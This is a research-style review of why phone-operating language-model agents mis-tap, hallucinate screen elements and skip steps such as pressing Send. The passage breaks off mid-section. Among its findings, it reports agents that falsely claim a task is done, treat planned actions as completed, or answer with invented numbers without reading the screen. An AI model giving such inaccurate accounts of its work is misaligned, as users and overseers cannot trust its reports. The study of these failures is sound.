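# Operational errors and omitted steps in language-model phone agents, and whether local app knowledge reduces them

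## What does a phone agent do at each step, and what must the model understand?

A phone agent uses a language model to carry out a user's request by operating the phone's apps, usually through the same screen a person would use. At each step, the model (called the backbone model) receives a picture or text description of the screen and chooses an action, such as a tap, which other software performs. Google already ships a phone agent, and its help page *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* describes how Gemini operates other apps in a virtual phone on the device while the user can watch, take over or stop the task. Android also has a more direct route, AppFunctions, which McCullough (2026) announced for Google in February. It lets apps offer functions that an assistant can call without going through the screen. InfoQ (2026) reported that screen automation is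 the fallback for apps that don't offer these functions.

Phone agents tap the wrong things and skip steps the task requires. One proposed remedy is a local knowledge base, which holds information about the apps on the device that the agent can search while it works. Whether it helps depends on what the model needs to understand to complete a task, and a single errand can illustrate most of this.

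### One errand, step by step

One task in *MobileRAG* (Loo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) requires the agent to find a nearby coffee shop on Google Maps, then text Mike the shop's name and say that the user will be waiting there.

In the first step, the agent captures the home screen and adds it to the model's prompt, along with the request and a record of earlier steps, which is still empty. The model selects one action, opening Maps. Software carries it out, the screen changes, and the agent checks whether the change was the intended one. Later steps repeat this process to tap the search field, type "coffee", pick a result, note its name, leave Maps, open Messages, find Mike, type the text and press Send. Finally, the model has to signal that the task is finished.

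A phone agent can't reliably plan the whole sequence at the start because it doesn't know which screen an app will open on. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in their survey *LLM-Powered GUI Agents in Phone Automation*, point out that it may be a promotion, a slow-loading page or whatever screen the user last visited. They describe the problem as a partially observable Markov decision process. The phone is in a true state s, an action a moves it to a new state s′ with probability P(s′|s, a), and the agent observes only part of the state. For example, whether Mike's message was sent is part of the state, but the screen may not show it.

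Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues (2024) built an agent called M3A for their experiments in *AndroidWorld*. After each action, the model checks the result by looking at the screens from before and after, then writes a short summary of what it intended, whether that worked, why it might have failed and what to try next. M3A uses these summaries as its history when choosing later actions. So if no summary records a café's name, the model no longer has the name once Messages fills the screen.

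### Two ways of seeing a screen

A phone agent can read the screen from a screenshot, which is a grid of pixels, or from the UI tree, a structured text description of on-screen elements that Android supplies to accessibility services such as screen readers. Each entry in the tree gives an element's type, text and position, whether it responds to a tap, and a short description if the developer wrote one. *AccessibilityNodeInfo*, Android Developers' official reference, cautions that the tree may not match the app's real layout one to one.

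The tree gives exact wording and positions, but only where developers have filled it in. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read*, measured the gaps in AndroidControl, a 2024 collection of recorded phone tasks. About 43% of the elements that needed a description had none. Among input controls (text fields, checkboxes, switches), the figure was 73%, or 69% if the grey hint text in a field counts as a name. These figures are upper bounds, because the tree does not distinguish decorative images from meaningful ones. The tree also lacks the contents of web pages embedded in an app. *Tactile* (2026), which covers computer-using agents more broadly, also describes stale entries for elements that are no longer there and custom components that appear as one large empty container.

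A screenshot has none of these gaps, but the model must find and read everything in it. According to *Tactile*, text recognition fails on low-contrast text, unusual fonts, animations and icon-only controls. Neither view reliably shows items further down a list until the agent scrolls.

Many agents therefore use both the screenshot and the tree. In set-of-mark prompting, software draws numbered boxes over the elements in the screenshot, so the model can answer "tap 7" instead of estimating coordinates. More input did not always help older models. When Rawles and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo, it completed 30.6% of their Android tasks from the tree alone and 25.4% with marked screenshots added. On a set of small web tasks, adding the screenshots raised the score from 59.7% to 67.7%, and they suspected this was because the trees for web content are often incomplete. These scores are now out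 of date, but poor trees are still a problem.

### From a decision to a tap

A phone agent chooses from a small set of actions. *MobileWorld* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists taps, double taps, long presses and drags at given coordinates, typing into the active field, scrolling, pressing the home, back and enter keys, and waiting. Its agents can also give the user an answer, mark the task as complete or infeasible, ask the user a question, or call an external tool.

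The model writes its choice as a short structured record, such as the word "click" with x and y coordinates. A program reads the record and sends the command to the phone. AndroidWorld does this through the Android Debug Bridge, a developer's tool for controlling Android devices. Other set-ups use Android's UI Automator or, on iPhones, XCTest. Apps take a moment to react, so AndroidWorld can wait for the screen to settle before the next observation. An agent that observes too early gets the old screen and may well press the button again. Nothing in this process checks whether a tap lands on the intended target, so a tap on an empty part of the screen goes through just like a tap on Send.

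### What the model has to work out

In the café errand the model has to settle, again and again:

- which app to use (easy here, since the user named both, and harder for "tell Mike where to meet me")
- what the current screen is and what it shows
- where on it the target is
- what it has already done, including the café name it has to carry from one app to the other
- whether the task is finished

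"Relying on model comprehension" means that all of these answers come from the model's training and its current input, with no outside information about the apps. Loo and colleagues blame this reliance for operational errors and omitted steps.

An operational error is a step in which the agent takes a wrong action, such as opening the conversation with the wrong Mike or typing the name of the café listed one line above the right one. An omitted step is an action the task requires that the agent never takes. The standard example is a message typed but never sent. Unlike an operational error, an omission can't be traced to a particular step, and every action in the log may look sensible. The two overlap when the agent declares success too soon, which is a wrong action that also causes it to omit remaining steps, such as pressing Send. *MobileBench-OL* (2026), a test built on Chinese apps, counts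 this case separately as early termination.

Researchers use the word "grounding" for two different things. Visual grounding is matching an intended target, such as "the Send button", to its place on the screen. Grounding in stored knowledge is basing a decision on a record about the app, such as a note that the paper-plane icon sends the message. The note identifies the icon, but the model can still fail to locate it on the screen. *Mobile-Agent-RAG* (2025), whose agent draws on stored and verified human runs, reports such failures and concludes that retrieval alone cannot make up for weak visual understanding.

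### How an agent looks something up

Stored knowledge is usually brought in through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches a store for relevant entries and adds them to the model's prompt before the model answers or acts. The search normally uses text embeddings. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and is trained to give texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. The program compares a query q with a stored entry d by computing their cosine similarity, cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖), which is the sum of the products of matching numbers divided by the product of the two vectors' lengths. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24/25 = 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) score 0. The highest-scoring entries go into the prompt. Loo and colleagues use this method to compare the user's query with descriptions of the installed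 apps, pass on the top three, and treat a best score below a set threshold as "no suitable app". The score measures similarity of meaning and doesn't show whether an entry is correct or up to date.

### How researchers test phone agents

One way to test an agent is to run it on a working phone, usually an emulated one, and check the result. AndroidWorld, the benchmark of Rawles and colleagues, has 116 tasks in 20 apps on an emulated Pixel 6. Names, dates and other details vary from run to run, and the agent typically gets twice as many steps as a person needed. A script then inspects the phone itself. For a text message, it looks in the message database for the right words sent to the right number, so an unsent draft fails. *MAPLE* (2026) notes that such scripts sometimes fail an agent that reached the goal by a valid route the script's author had not foreseen.

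Kong and colleagues built MobileWorld after the best agents had exceeded a 90% success rate on AndroidWorld. Both benchmarks use 20 apps, but MobileWorld's 201 tasks take an average of 27.8 steps, compared with 14.3 in AndroidWorld, and 62.2% of them involve more than one app, compared with 9.5%. The café errand would be more typical of MobileWorld. In 22.4% of MobileWorld's tasks, the request leaves out essential information, such as an email address that isn't on the phone, and the agent has to ask for it.

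The quicker method uses recorded trajectories. A person performs the task once, and the agent is then shown each recorded screen and must predict the person's next action. Under the scoring rules in *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* (2026), a tap is correct if it falls inside the target element, typed text if it matches the recorded text, and a scroll if it goes in the recorded direction. This method is repeatable, but it can unfairly mark a valid action as wrong, such as when the person chose one café and the agent taps another that is just as near. *AndroidLens* (2025) addresses this by accepting any of several valid routes. Testing on recordings is also lenient, because the agent always resumes from the person's screen and its errors never accumulate, as *Mobile-Agent-v3* (2025) observes.

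Studies of phone agents often use three measures. Step accuracy is the share of individual actions that are correct; Loo and colleagues call their version action fidelity. The completion ratio is the share of a task's sub-goals that the agent reached. Task success rate is the share of tasks in which the agent did everything the user asked. If an agent finds the café, opens Mike's conversation and writes the message but doesn't send it, its completion ratio is three out of four and the task counts as a failure.

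### Why good steps can add up to failed tasks

If a task needs N steps and the agent gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets them all right with probability p^N. At 95% per step, that is about 49% for 14 steps and 24% for 28. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calculates that even at 99% per step, the probability drops below one half at 69 steps.

The recorded tests in *UItron* (2025) come close to this. They cover 109 tasks in Chinese apps with 545 steps, an average of five per task. A task counts as done only if every step matches the recording. The third column below is the step accuracy raised to the fifth power.

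| Model | Step accuracy (%) | Predicted task success (%) | Measured task success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-7B | 75.1 | 23.9 | 22.4 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 77.4 | 27.8 | 29.3 |
| UI-TARS-72B | 80.5 | 33.8 | 32.8 |
| UItron-7B | 82.7 | 38.7 | 40.5 |
| UItron-72B | 84.1 | 42.1 | 47.4 |

Nine points of step accuracy separate the top row from the bottom one, and task success more than doubles.

Multiplying success rates predicts results less accurately on a live phone, because an agent that opens the wrong conversation can go back. UItron-72B did better live, at 54.1%, though on 86 of the tasks and with GPT-4o as the judge. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) shows a similar gap outside phones, using chains of software tasks that GPT-5.5 passes 94.9% of the time individually. Multiplication predicts a 35% success rate for a chain of twenty, but the model achieved 72.7%, partly because it coped better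 than the formula assumes and partly because the grading of chains skipped some intermediate checks.

Step accuracy can even rank agents in the wrong order. In live tests by Loo and colleagues, their own agent got 86.4% of its actions right, reached 91.2% of the sub-goals and completed 80.0% of the tasks. An earlier agent, Mobile-Agent-E, got slightly more of its actions right (87.6%) but completed only 72.5% of the tasks. A wrong tap that the agent reverses lowers its step accuracy without preventing it from completing the task, while choosing the wrong recipient makes the task fail. Omitted steps can instead inflate step accuracy. If only the actions an agent took are counted, an agent that takes nine correct actions but never taps Send scores 100%, even though Mike doesn't receive the message.

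## How do phone agents misread screens and choose wrong actions?

A wrong tap looks much the same in a log whatever caused it, but the remedy depends on the cause. There are four main ones:

- The element never reaches the model. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Need to See Everything?*, describe an agent that couldn't search Google Play Books because its description of the screen lacked the search bar.
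- The model acts on something that isn't there. Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *HalluClear*, asked a model to return to the previous screen, and it tried to tap a back arrow in the bottom-left corner. The screen had no such arrow.
- The model can read the screen but picks the wrong element. An agent creating a new contact for Zhang and colleagues confused the last-name field with the phone-number field.
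- The model picks the right element and misses it. In another test by Jin and colleagues, a model set out to press "Continue listening" and tapped an inactive part of the screen.

Sorting failures by cause takes some judgement. For *MobileWeave* (2026), two researchers independently sorted 50 failed phone tasks into five categories, including visual grounding, planning and omitted subtasks. They agreed on 90% of the tasks.

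### Elements that never reach the model

Zhang and colleagues built a test called DailyDroid to find out where phone agents fail in everyday apps. It has 75 tasks in 25 apps, including Gmail, Spotify, Instagram and Google Maps, with one easy, one medium and one hard task per app. For example, an easy task is to set an alarm for 6:30, and a hard one is to create a weekly calendar event with a guest and a reminder.

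The researchers used AutoTask, an open-source agent that turns the UI tree into simplified web code for the model to read. They switched off its knowledge and memory modules to see how the models perform without stored help. GPT-4o and o4-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, each attempted every task twice, once with text alone and once with a screenshot added, for a total of 300 runs. Each run could take at most ten steps. One researcher then read the logs of all the failed runs and classified the failures.

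| Model and input | Completed | Interface not retrieved | Wrong prediction | Step limit reached | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, text | 20 (26.7%) | 27 (36.0%) | 10 (13.3%) | 0 | 18 (24.0%) |
| GPT-4o, text and screenshot | 24 (32.0%) | 27 (36.0%) | 7 (9.3%) | 1 (1.3%) | 16 (21.3%) |
| o4-mini, text | 22 (29.3%) | 25 (33.3%) | 7 (9.3%) | 3 (4.0%) | 18 (24.0%) |
| o4-mini, text and screenshot | 25 (33.3%) | 25 (33.3%) | 3 (4.0%) | 7 (9.3%) | 15 (20.0%) |

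The retrieval column combines runs the researchers stopped early, usually after four or five steps, with runs that failed later for the same reason. The paper has two small inconsistencies. It gives both 29 and 30 as the number of early, "system-level" failures for o4-mini with text, and it reports GPT-4o's 7 wrong predictions out of 75 as 10.8%.

In about a third of the runs, AutoTask couldn't fetch the app's whole interface. Creating a Reddit post and viewing an Instagram post both failed this way. Adding screenshots didn't change the number of these failures, because AutoTask can only act on elements it finds in the UI tree. With a screenshot, the model sometimes worked out the correct next step but had no element to press. An agent that taps at coordinates doesn't have this limitation, so the one-third figure applies more to AutoTask on an Android 11 emulator than to phone agents in general.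 The researchers had first tried a newer version of Android, but its accessibility service couldn't supply detailed trees for most system apps.

Screenshots did help when the agent could reach a button but the text didn't make clear what it was. During a phone call, the agent couldn't find the hang-up button from text alone, but with a screenshot it recognised the red icon and pressed it. Adding screenshots multiplied the cost of running the models by about 25.

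Some controls are missing from both the text and the screenshot because the app reveals them only after another action. Choi, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough*, call the resulting error "hidden operation blindness" and consider it specific to desktop software, where many commands are inside menus. Phones have a similar problem with the long press, which usually has no visible sign. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) describes agents that kept tapping or scrolling indefinitely when they needed a long press to delete a file in the Markor notes app or place a marker on an OsmAnd map.

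### Wrong choices on a readable screen

In the DailyDroid runs classed as wrong predictions, the model had the elements it needed but chose wrongly. These errors were less common with o4-mini, a reasoning model, than with GPT-4o. The rate fell from 13.3% to 9.3% when both models had only text, and from 9.3% to 4.0% when both also had screenshots. These are differences of three and four runs out of 75, and each task ran only once per setting, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

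The contact-field error is one case of an agent misreading a screen or choosing a wrong action. The study's most instructive case, a request for a 25-minute timer, is effectively another. The model could recognise the keypad but consistently chose 5 before 2. Zhang and colleagues blame a counter-intuitive design and the model's lack of prior knowledge about the app. They suggest giving models instructions for such tasks or redesigning the controls, but tested neither.

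*Beyond the GUI Paradigm* also reports errors with time controls. Simple Calendar Pro uses a 24-hour clock face with two rings of numbers. Agents tapped a number on the wrong ring, which left the start time at its default of 16:00.

Wrong choices result partly from how an agent passes information to its model. After each action, AutoTask's reflection module evaluates the result and proposes what to do next. A separate prediction module then chooses the action. In failed runs, the reflection module often proposed the right action and the prediction module chose a different one. The prediction module received only the current screen and the list of previous actions, so it lacked context that the reflection module had.

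Ten o4-mini runs hit the ten-step limit, compared with one GPT-4o run, because o4-mini's better reasoning led it to go back and correct mistakes more often. Zhang and colleagues expect that a higher limit would turn some of these failures into successes.

GPT-4o and o4-mini are old models, so DailyDroid's success rates don't show what current agents can do. The best model in *AndroidDaily* (Sui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) completed 62.0% of 350 tasks in 94 commercial apps. *AndroidDaily* identifies three main problems, one of which is that models lose some of their ability when they must work within an agent's required format. A wrong choice therefore doesn't prove that the underlying model can't make the right one.

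### Buttons that are not there

A hallucinated element is a button, field or screen state that the model acts on although it isn't there. Jin and colleagues use "hallucination" more broadly, for any clearly bad action that the agent could have avoided with the information it had. Let s̃ be that information (the screen, the request and the history), a the agent's action and a* the best action available. Q is the reward the agent can expect after an action if it behaves as well as possible from then on. The action is a hallucination if the agent gives it a higher probability than a*, and if

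Q(s̃, a*) − Q(s̃, a) > δ,

where δ is a tolerance for small mistakes. The definition excludes errors that nobody could have avoided from the same screen, such as failing to press a search bar that never appeared. Nobody can calculate Q for a real phone task, so human experts who see only what the agent saw stand in for the ideal agent.

From failures on recorded phone tasks, they derived eight types of hallucination:

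| Type | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Screen state | The model misjudges what the screen as a whole shows |
| Element existence | It perceives an element that isn't there |
| Element attribute | It mistakes an element's appearance, function or response to touch |
| Element relation | It mistakes how elements relate to each other or to the screen |
| Instruction | It ignores the instruction for the current step |
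| Context | Its reasoning contradicts the history, the available actions or its own final action |
| Logic | Its reasoning doesn't hold together |
| Fact | It invents general knowledge |

The first four are failures of perception and the rest are failures of reasoning. The imaginary back arrow is an error of element existence. The missed "Continue listening" button counts as an error of element relation, even though the model had identified the right button. The classification therefore doesn't distinguish choosing the wrong target from choosing the right one and missing it.

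To measure how often agents hallucinate, Jin and colleagues used other AI models as judges, which they first tested on answers labelled by experts. Gemini-3's labels matched the experts' 81.4% of the time, Seed-1.8's 68.8% and Qwen3-VL's 60.0%. The judges then assessed three small models on a shared set of queries chosen because they tend to produce errors, so the rates are presumably higher than in ordinary use. By Gemini-3's count, Qwen2.5-VL-7B hallucinated on 57.5% of the queries, GUI-Owl-7B on 54.5% and UI-TARS-1.5-7B on 41.3%. The judges' counts differed considerably, with Seed-1.8 putting GUI-Owl-7B at 39.0%.

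The three models erred in different ways. The most common error of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general-purpose model, was misjudging the relations between elements. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which was trained to operate interfaces, made fewer perception errors but ignored instructions more often. For example, it tried to open the settings when the current step was to click the first slide of a presentation.

To reduce these errors, the researchers trained each model on about 9,000 examples of a fixed routine. The model describes the relevant parts of the screen, compares them with the goal and the history, decides what to do, and checks that its action matches the decision. Hallucination rates, again measured using Gemini-3, fell to between 21% and 25%. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fine-tuning without the routine cut the rate from 57.5% to 39.2%, which was more than half of the total drop. Adding the routine lowered the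 rate to 29.3%, and further reinforcement learning lowered it to 25.0%.

Step accuracy usually rose when hallucinations fell. On AndroidControl tasks where the model received only the overall goal, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's step accuracy rose from 47.2% to 66.7%. But on similar tasks from GUI-Odyssey, another collection of phone recordings, UI-TARS-1.5-7B's accuracy rose only from 63.2% to 63.3%, although its hallucination rate roughly halved. Some of the training examples came from these two collections, so the gains may be smaller on unfamiliar data.

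Better software could stop some hallucinated elements before they do harm. Shao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software*, examined 40 open-source agents, seven of them for phones. They confirmed 335 failures in the tools that connect a model to an interface. Of these, 88 were observation defects, in which the tools gave the agent a false or incomplete view of the screen or passed one on without checking it. One occurred in AppAgent, a phone agent whose model picks screen elements by number. The model chose element 70 when there were only 66, and the program produced an error. Checking the number against the list would have caught the mistake.

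About 35 of the 88 defects involved such non-existent targets or false reports of success. In another 39, the agent matched a real target to the wrong place or element. The remaining 14 or so hid something important about the state of the interface. On a desktop computer, for example, an agent's transparent status window covered WhatsApp's Send button and received the click, so the message wasn't sent. These counts don't show how often users encounter each defect, because the researchers started from bug reports and looked for the same mistakes in the other agents.

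A model can also invent an answer instead of looking it up. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* describes agents that opened an app to find information, then replied at the next step with a guessed number or a made-up list, without reading the screen.

### The right target in the wrong place

A model that taps by coordinates can identify the right target but give coordinates that miss it. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025) separated such near misses from misidentifications in *Understanding GUI Agent Localization Biases through Logit Sharpness*. They scattered unusual icons over Windows wallpapers and asked two small models, ShowUI-2B and UGround-V1-2B, to locate one of the icons. Because they knew where every icon was, they could tell whether a wrong answer fell just outside the target, near another icon or far from every icon. Many errors were near misses, and few were far from every icon.

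On ScreenSpot, a collection of phone, desktop and web screenshots, ShowUI-2B hit the target 75.9% of the time. Another 8.6% of its answers, over a third of its misses, were within a relative distance of 0.05 of the target.

They also looked for signs of uncertainty in how the models chose digits. Before writing a digit, a model gives each of the ten possibilities a score, called a logit. If the right digit is 6, then 5 and 7 should also score fairly well, because they stand for nearby positions, while 1 should score badly. The Peak Sharpness Score combines the height of the highest logit with the average slope on each side of it. Let v₀ to v₉ be the logits and m the highest. When the peak is at a digit p from 1 to 8, the formula is

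PSS = 4.5 · m · [p · |a_left| + (9 − p) · |a_right|] / 9,

where a_left = (m − v₀)/p and a_right = (v₉ − m)/(9 − p) are the average slopes. This simplifies to

PSS = m · [m − (v₀ + v₉)/2].

So the score depends only on the peak and the logits of 0 and 9, not on the digits next to the peak, which were the reason for devising the score.

The scores still differed between kinds of error. ShowUI-2B averaged 0.59 for correct answers, 0.54 for near misses and 0.40 for other errors, while UGround-V1-2B averaged 0.52, 0.43 and 0.25. The difference between correct answers and near misses was not statistically significant, which is consistent with the model having recognised the target in both cases. However, the standard deviations were around 0.3, so the score would not reliably warn of an error on any single tap. For a third model, Qwen2-VL-7B, the averages were almost identical.

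Small icons produce many of the near misses, so the researchers tried cropping the screenshot to 80% of its original width and height around the model's first answer and asking again. For both ShowUI-2B and UGround-V1-2B, this improved accuracy in five of six categories but lowered it for phone icons, from 75.5% to 72.9% for ShowUI-2B and from 72.0% to 66.4% for UGround-V1-2B. Phone elements with text were much easier to find, and ShowUI-2B found 92.3% of them before cropping.

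Agents can also miss a target that has moved. *AndroidReality* (2026) tested agents after changes to display density, theme or screen orientation. The agents often tapped empty space or a neighbouring element instead of the target's new position, and they didn't look for the target again when nothing happened. The screen may also change before a slow model finishes its answer, so that the tap lands on a layout the model hasn't seen. Sui and colleagues list this among the main causes of failure in commercial apps.

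### Pop-ups, calls and other disturbances

*RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much ordinary disturbances add to these errors. Its phone tests cover 35 tasks in five open-source apps, with seven kinds of disturbance: overlays, promotions, larger or smaller text, screen rotation, the on-screen keyboard, incoming calls and heads-up notifications, which drop over the top of the screen. Two agents, Mobile-Agent-E and AppAgent, tried each task with and without a disturbance. Both used GPT-5.5, had up to ten steps and passed a task if any of three attempts succeeded.

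Without disturbances, Mobile-Agent-E and AppAgent each completed 14 of the 35 tasks (40.0%). With disturbances, Mobile-Agent-E completed nine (25.7%) and AppAgent three (8.6%). People who tried a sample of the disturbed tasks, on phones and on the web, finished all of them within ten steps, so the disturbances hadn't made the tasks impossible.

The agents also became less safe. In the undisturbed runs, neither took any action the researchers had marked as unsafe. With disturbances, the share of safe runs fell to 80.0% for Mobile-Agent-E and 54.3% for AppAgent.

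Calls and heads-up notifications were among the most damaging disturbances, in some cases eliminating every success. However, the 35 tasks were spread over seven disturbances, so each result is based on only a few tasks. The phone agents lost 35.8% and 78.6% of their successes, while five web and desktop agents lost between 13.8% and 42.9%. Across all platforms, timing disturbances, such as delays and interruptions, reduced success by 35.3%, and purely visual ones reduced it by 16.0%. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from the screen changing while the agent is working.

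The two phone agents used the same model, so their designs must explain most of the difference between them. AppAgent selects labelled elements taken from the UI tree, while Mobile-Agent-E taps at coordinates and checks the result of each action in a separate stage. In the wider comparison, agents that used coordinates tended to cope better with visual disturbances. Wu and colleagues treat this as something to investigate further, since the agents differ in many other ways.

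### Which of these errors could stored app knowledge prevent?

Stored knowledge can help most when the model can read the screen but doesn't know how the app works. A short note could explain the order in which the timer takes its digits, which ring of the clock face holds the afternoon hours, or that deleting a file takes a long press. It couldn't identify which of two contacts named Mike the user meant, or fix an agent that doesn't pass context to its own prediction module. A stronger model may also make some notes unnecessary, as o4-mini's lower rate of wrong predictions suggests. These examples don't show how many wrong choices come from unfamiliarity with an app.

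App knowledge only partly helps with elements that never reach the model. An agent that knows a command is behind a menu can open the menu. But knowing about a button doesn't help if the software has no way to press it, as the DailyDroid runs with screenshots showed. The agent could store the button's coordinates, but these would fail as soon as the user rotated the phone or changed the display density.

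A record of what a screen normally contains could also expose a hallucinated element, such as a back arrow on a page that has never had one. Where the live list of elements is complete, it is a better check because it describes the current screen, while an outdated record could lead an agent to expect a button that the app no longer has. The live list would have been enough to reject AppAgent's tap on element 70.

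Written notes can do little to help a model that knows its target but misses it, and stored screenshots can make it miss more often. Choi and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini full screenshots from earlier successful runs on desktop tasks. Misreadings of the screen fell from 73.1% to 69.6%, but clicks that missed the intended target rose from 27.5% to 36.1%. The researchers think irrelevant detail in the extra images distracted the model. When they stored only a small crop around each earlier action, both kinds of error were less common than with no stored images.

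## Why do agents leave out steps, and how does one error affect the rest of a task?

An agent can write the right message to the right person and still fail because it never presses Send. Omissions like this usually happen because the plan lacks the step, the agent loses track of its progress, it treats a failed action as successful, or it stops too early. Any of these can also cause later errors, because the agent chooses each new action partly based on which steps it treats as done.

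### Four ways to leave a message unsent

A plan for the café errand might end with "type the message to Mike" and leave out pressing Send, so an agent could follow it perfectly without sending the message. Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, describe a similar omission in a desktop task, exporting a slide as res.png. The agent opened the export dialog, chose the PNG format and went straight to the Save button without entering the file name. In *Are We There Yet?* (2026), a study of desktop agents for blind users, an agent asked to save a Word file as a PDF selected PDF but never pressed Save. An agent in *JarvisGUI* (2026) took a photo but didn't give it the required name, because its planner couldn't work out what to do next.

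Agents can also lose track of their progress during long tasks. In *A Task-State Representation for Long-Horizon Mobile GUI Agents*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain that phone agents typically keep only the last few screenshots, plus a text record of their earlier reasoning and actions. Once the early screenshots are gone, the agent has to judge its progress from the text, which can include planned actions that were never carried out. Suppose it types the message but goes back to Maps to check the café's name before sending it. If its notes include "now I'll send this to Mike", it may conclude that the message has been sent. Zheng and colleagues call this "progress hallucination" and distinguish it from goal drift, in which the agent gradually loses sight of the request itself.

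An agent's attempt to tap Send can fail, for instance because the tap lands beside the button. Software can require better evidence of success than the attempt. *From Interaction to Capability* (2026) uses a prompt that lets the model report an outcome only if the screen shows it for the right object and values. A draft or the disappearance of a form doesn't count. One agent in *MobileWeave* had no such requirement. Its task was to read a WeChat contact's signature and publish it as a post. It read the signature, opened the contact's page of posts, tapped a camera icon there, then stopped and claimed to have published the post.

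An agent can also cause errors by believing that a completed step still needs doing. In another *MobileWeave* example, the agent had to unfollow most of the accounts on a Mastodon list. After each successful tap on the button, it tapped again. By then the button had changed to Follow, so the second tap undid the first.

Finally, an agent may stop before it finishes the task. *Mobile-Agent-E* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compares its agent with an earlier one, Mobile-Agent-v2, on a shopping task. The agents had to find the cheapest Nintendo Switch Joy-Con on Amazon, Walmart and Best Buy, and stop at the screen for adding it to the cart. Mobile-Agent-v2 stopped after two of the three apps, so it couldn't know whether the third shop was cheaper. Mobile-Agent-E visited all three and finished in the one with the best deal. The researchers picked this single task to illustrate their improvement,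 so it doesn't show how often agents stop early.

*Are We There Yet?* gives a rough figure for desktop software. Of 2,148 attempts that got partway through a task, 410 (19.1%) involved a failure to recognise when to stop. Those 410 also include attempts in which the agent carried on too long, such as one where it created a new Excel sheet as instructed and then kept adding more.

Some apps block an agent that skips a step, which reveals the omission, while others let it continue without a warning. A *MobileWeave* agent buying a train ticket pressed "Submit order" five times without effect before it detected that it hadn't selected a passenger. Another agent read in an email that a meeting was on November 15 at 3 pm, but saved the event for October 16 at 1 pm because it never changed the default date and start time. The calendar app accepted those defaults, and a messaging app will similarly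 keep a draft that an agent hasn't sent.

### How recovery changes with time

Bu and colleagues built GUI-RobustEval, a benchmark that tests whether agents can recover from real agent mistakes. They collected about 1,500 failed runs by 12 agents on OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks. Human experts then found the action that caused each failure and gave it one or more of 11 labels. In each of the 1,216 test cases, software replays a run through the mistake and zero, one, three or five steps after it, then hands the computer and the history to a different agent, which has to finish the task.

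All of this is desktop work, and Bu and colleagues leave phones to future research. The percentages therefore can't be treated as phone results, though failing to press Save in an office program is much like failing to press Send in Messages.

The label "Miss Necessary Step" covers agents that skip a critical action, such as clicking Save or pasting copied data. It accounts for 67 of the 518 labels the experts assigned. Only two labels were more common: grounding failures (105), in which the agent picks the right action but carries it out inaccurately, and ineffective actions (68), which change nothing. The labels apply to the original runs, and one run can have several, so the 67 are not a share of the 1,216 test cases.

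Missed steps were also harder to repair than many other errors. Agents completed the task 28.6% of the time after missing a step, compared with 42.6% after an ineffective action and 43.1% after using the wrong interface element. The rate was only 12.7% after they worked on the wrong file, slide or range of cells. A likely reason is that a click with no effect leaves the screen unchanged, which the agent can notice, whereas a run with a missing step can look like normal progress.

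The table shows how often some of the agents finished the task, by the number of steps since the error. The last column is the share of cases in which the agent recognised in its first thought after the handover that something was wrong.

| Agent | 0 steps (%) | 1 step (%) | 3 steps (%) | 5 steps (%) | Noticed at once (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 55.1 | 46.1 | 36.9 | 33.5 | 65.4 |
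| Jedi-7B with GPT-5.1 | 55.8 | 44.2 | 32.2 | 29.1 | 34.6 |
| RoTS-32B | 49.7 | 41.8 | 36.5 | 33.2 | 58.8 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 39.6 | 34.2 | 27.8 | 23.3 | 38.0 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 28.7 | 15.6 | 8.1 | 10.4 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 23.4 | 16.5 | 13.1 | 11.2 | 33.9 |

Every agent's success rate was at least a third lower five steps after the error than immediately after it. The rate fell least for RoTS-32B, which Bu and colleagues trained on examples of recovery. They suggest that success declines because the computer has moved further from the goal and because the history since the error misleads the agent.

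The drop from zero steps to one is hard to interpret, because *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* describes the zero setting in two ways. In one passage, the agent takes over immediately after the mistake, and in another, it takes over from a run that contains no mistake yet. In the second case, part of the drop comes from the mistake itself. The decline from one step to five doesn't have this ambiguity, and it is still large.

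An agent can detect an error and still fail to fix it. GPT-5.1 detected about a third of the errors whether it worked alone or with Jedi-7B, a separate model that finds targets on the screen. It completed 29.1% of the tasks at five steps with Jedi-7B and 11.2% alone. On average, the pair also completed more tasks than it had detected errors in, so in some cases it must have detected the error later or corrected it without reporting it.

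Many errors give the agent little sign that something is wrong. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), another study of computer-using agents, labelled 619 failures. In 602 of them the error became evident during the recorded run, and in 361 of those (60.0%) the first evidence appeared only at the final step. Most of the failures were wrong decisions rather than wrong clicks. When an error first shows at the final step, the agent may have to go back through most of the task to find it.

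### Finding the error that decided a phone task

*MobileWeave* identifies the "decisive error" in each failed phone-agent run, which is the first mistake that the agent did not correct and that caused the task to fail. If the agent runs out of steps, the decisive error is whatever started the unproductive behaviour.

GPT-6 Astra sorted the runs. For each one, it listed the subtasks the request required, compared every screenshot with what the agent had written and done, and used the benchmark's verdict to work backwards from the unmet requirement. It was instructed to trust the screenshots over the agent's own account. Two of the researchers also sorted 50 of the runs, and the model agreed with one of them on 94% and with the other on 96%, more often than the two researchers agreed with each other.

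The researchers compared Qwen3-VL-8B, a small general-purpose model, with MobileWeave-8B, the same model after training on their synthetic phone tasks. The table shows the number of failed runs on AndroidWorld and on AndroidLab, a benchmark of 138 tasks in nine apps. Each model attempted every task twice.

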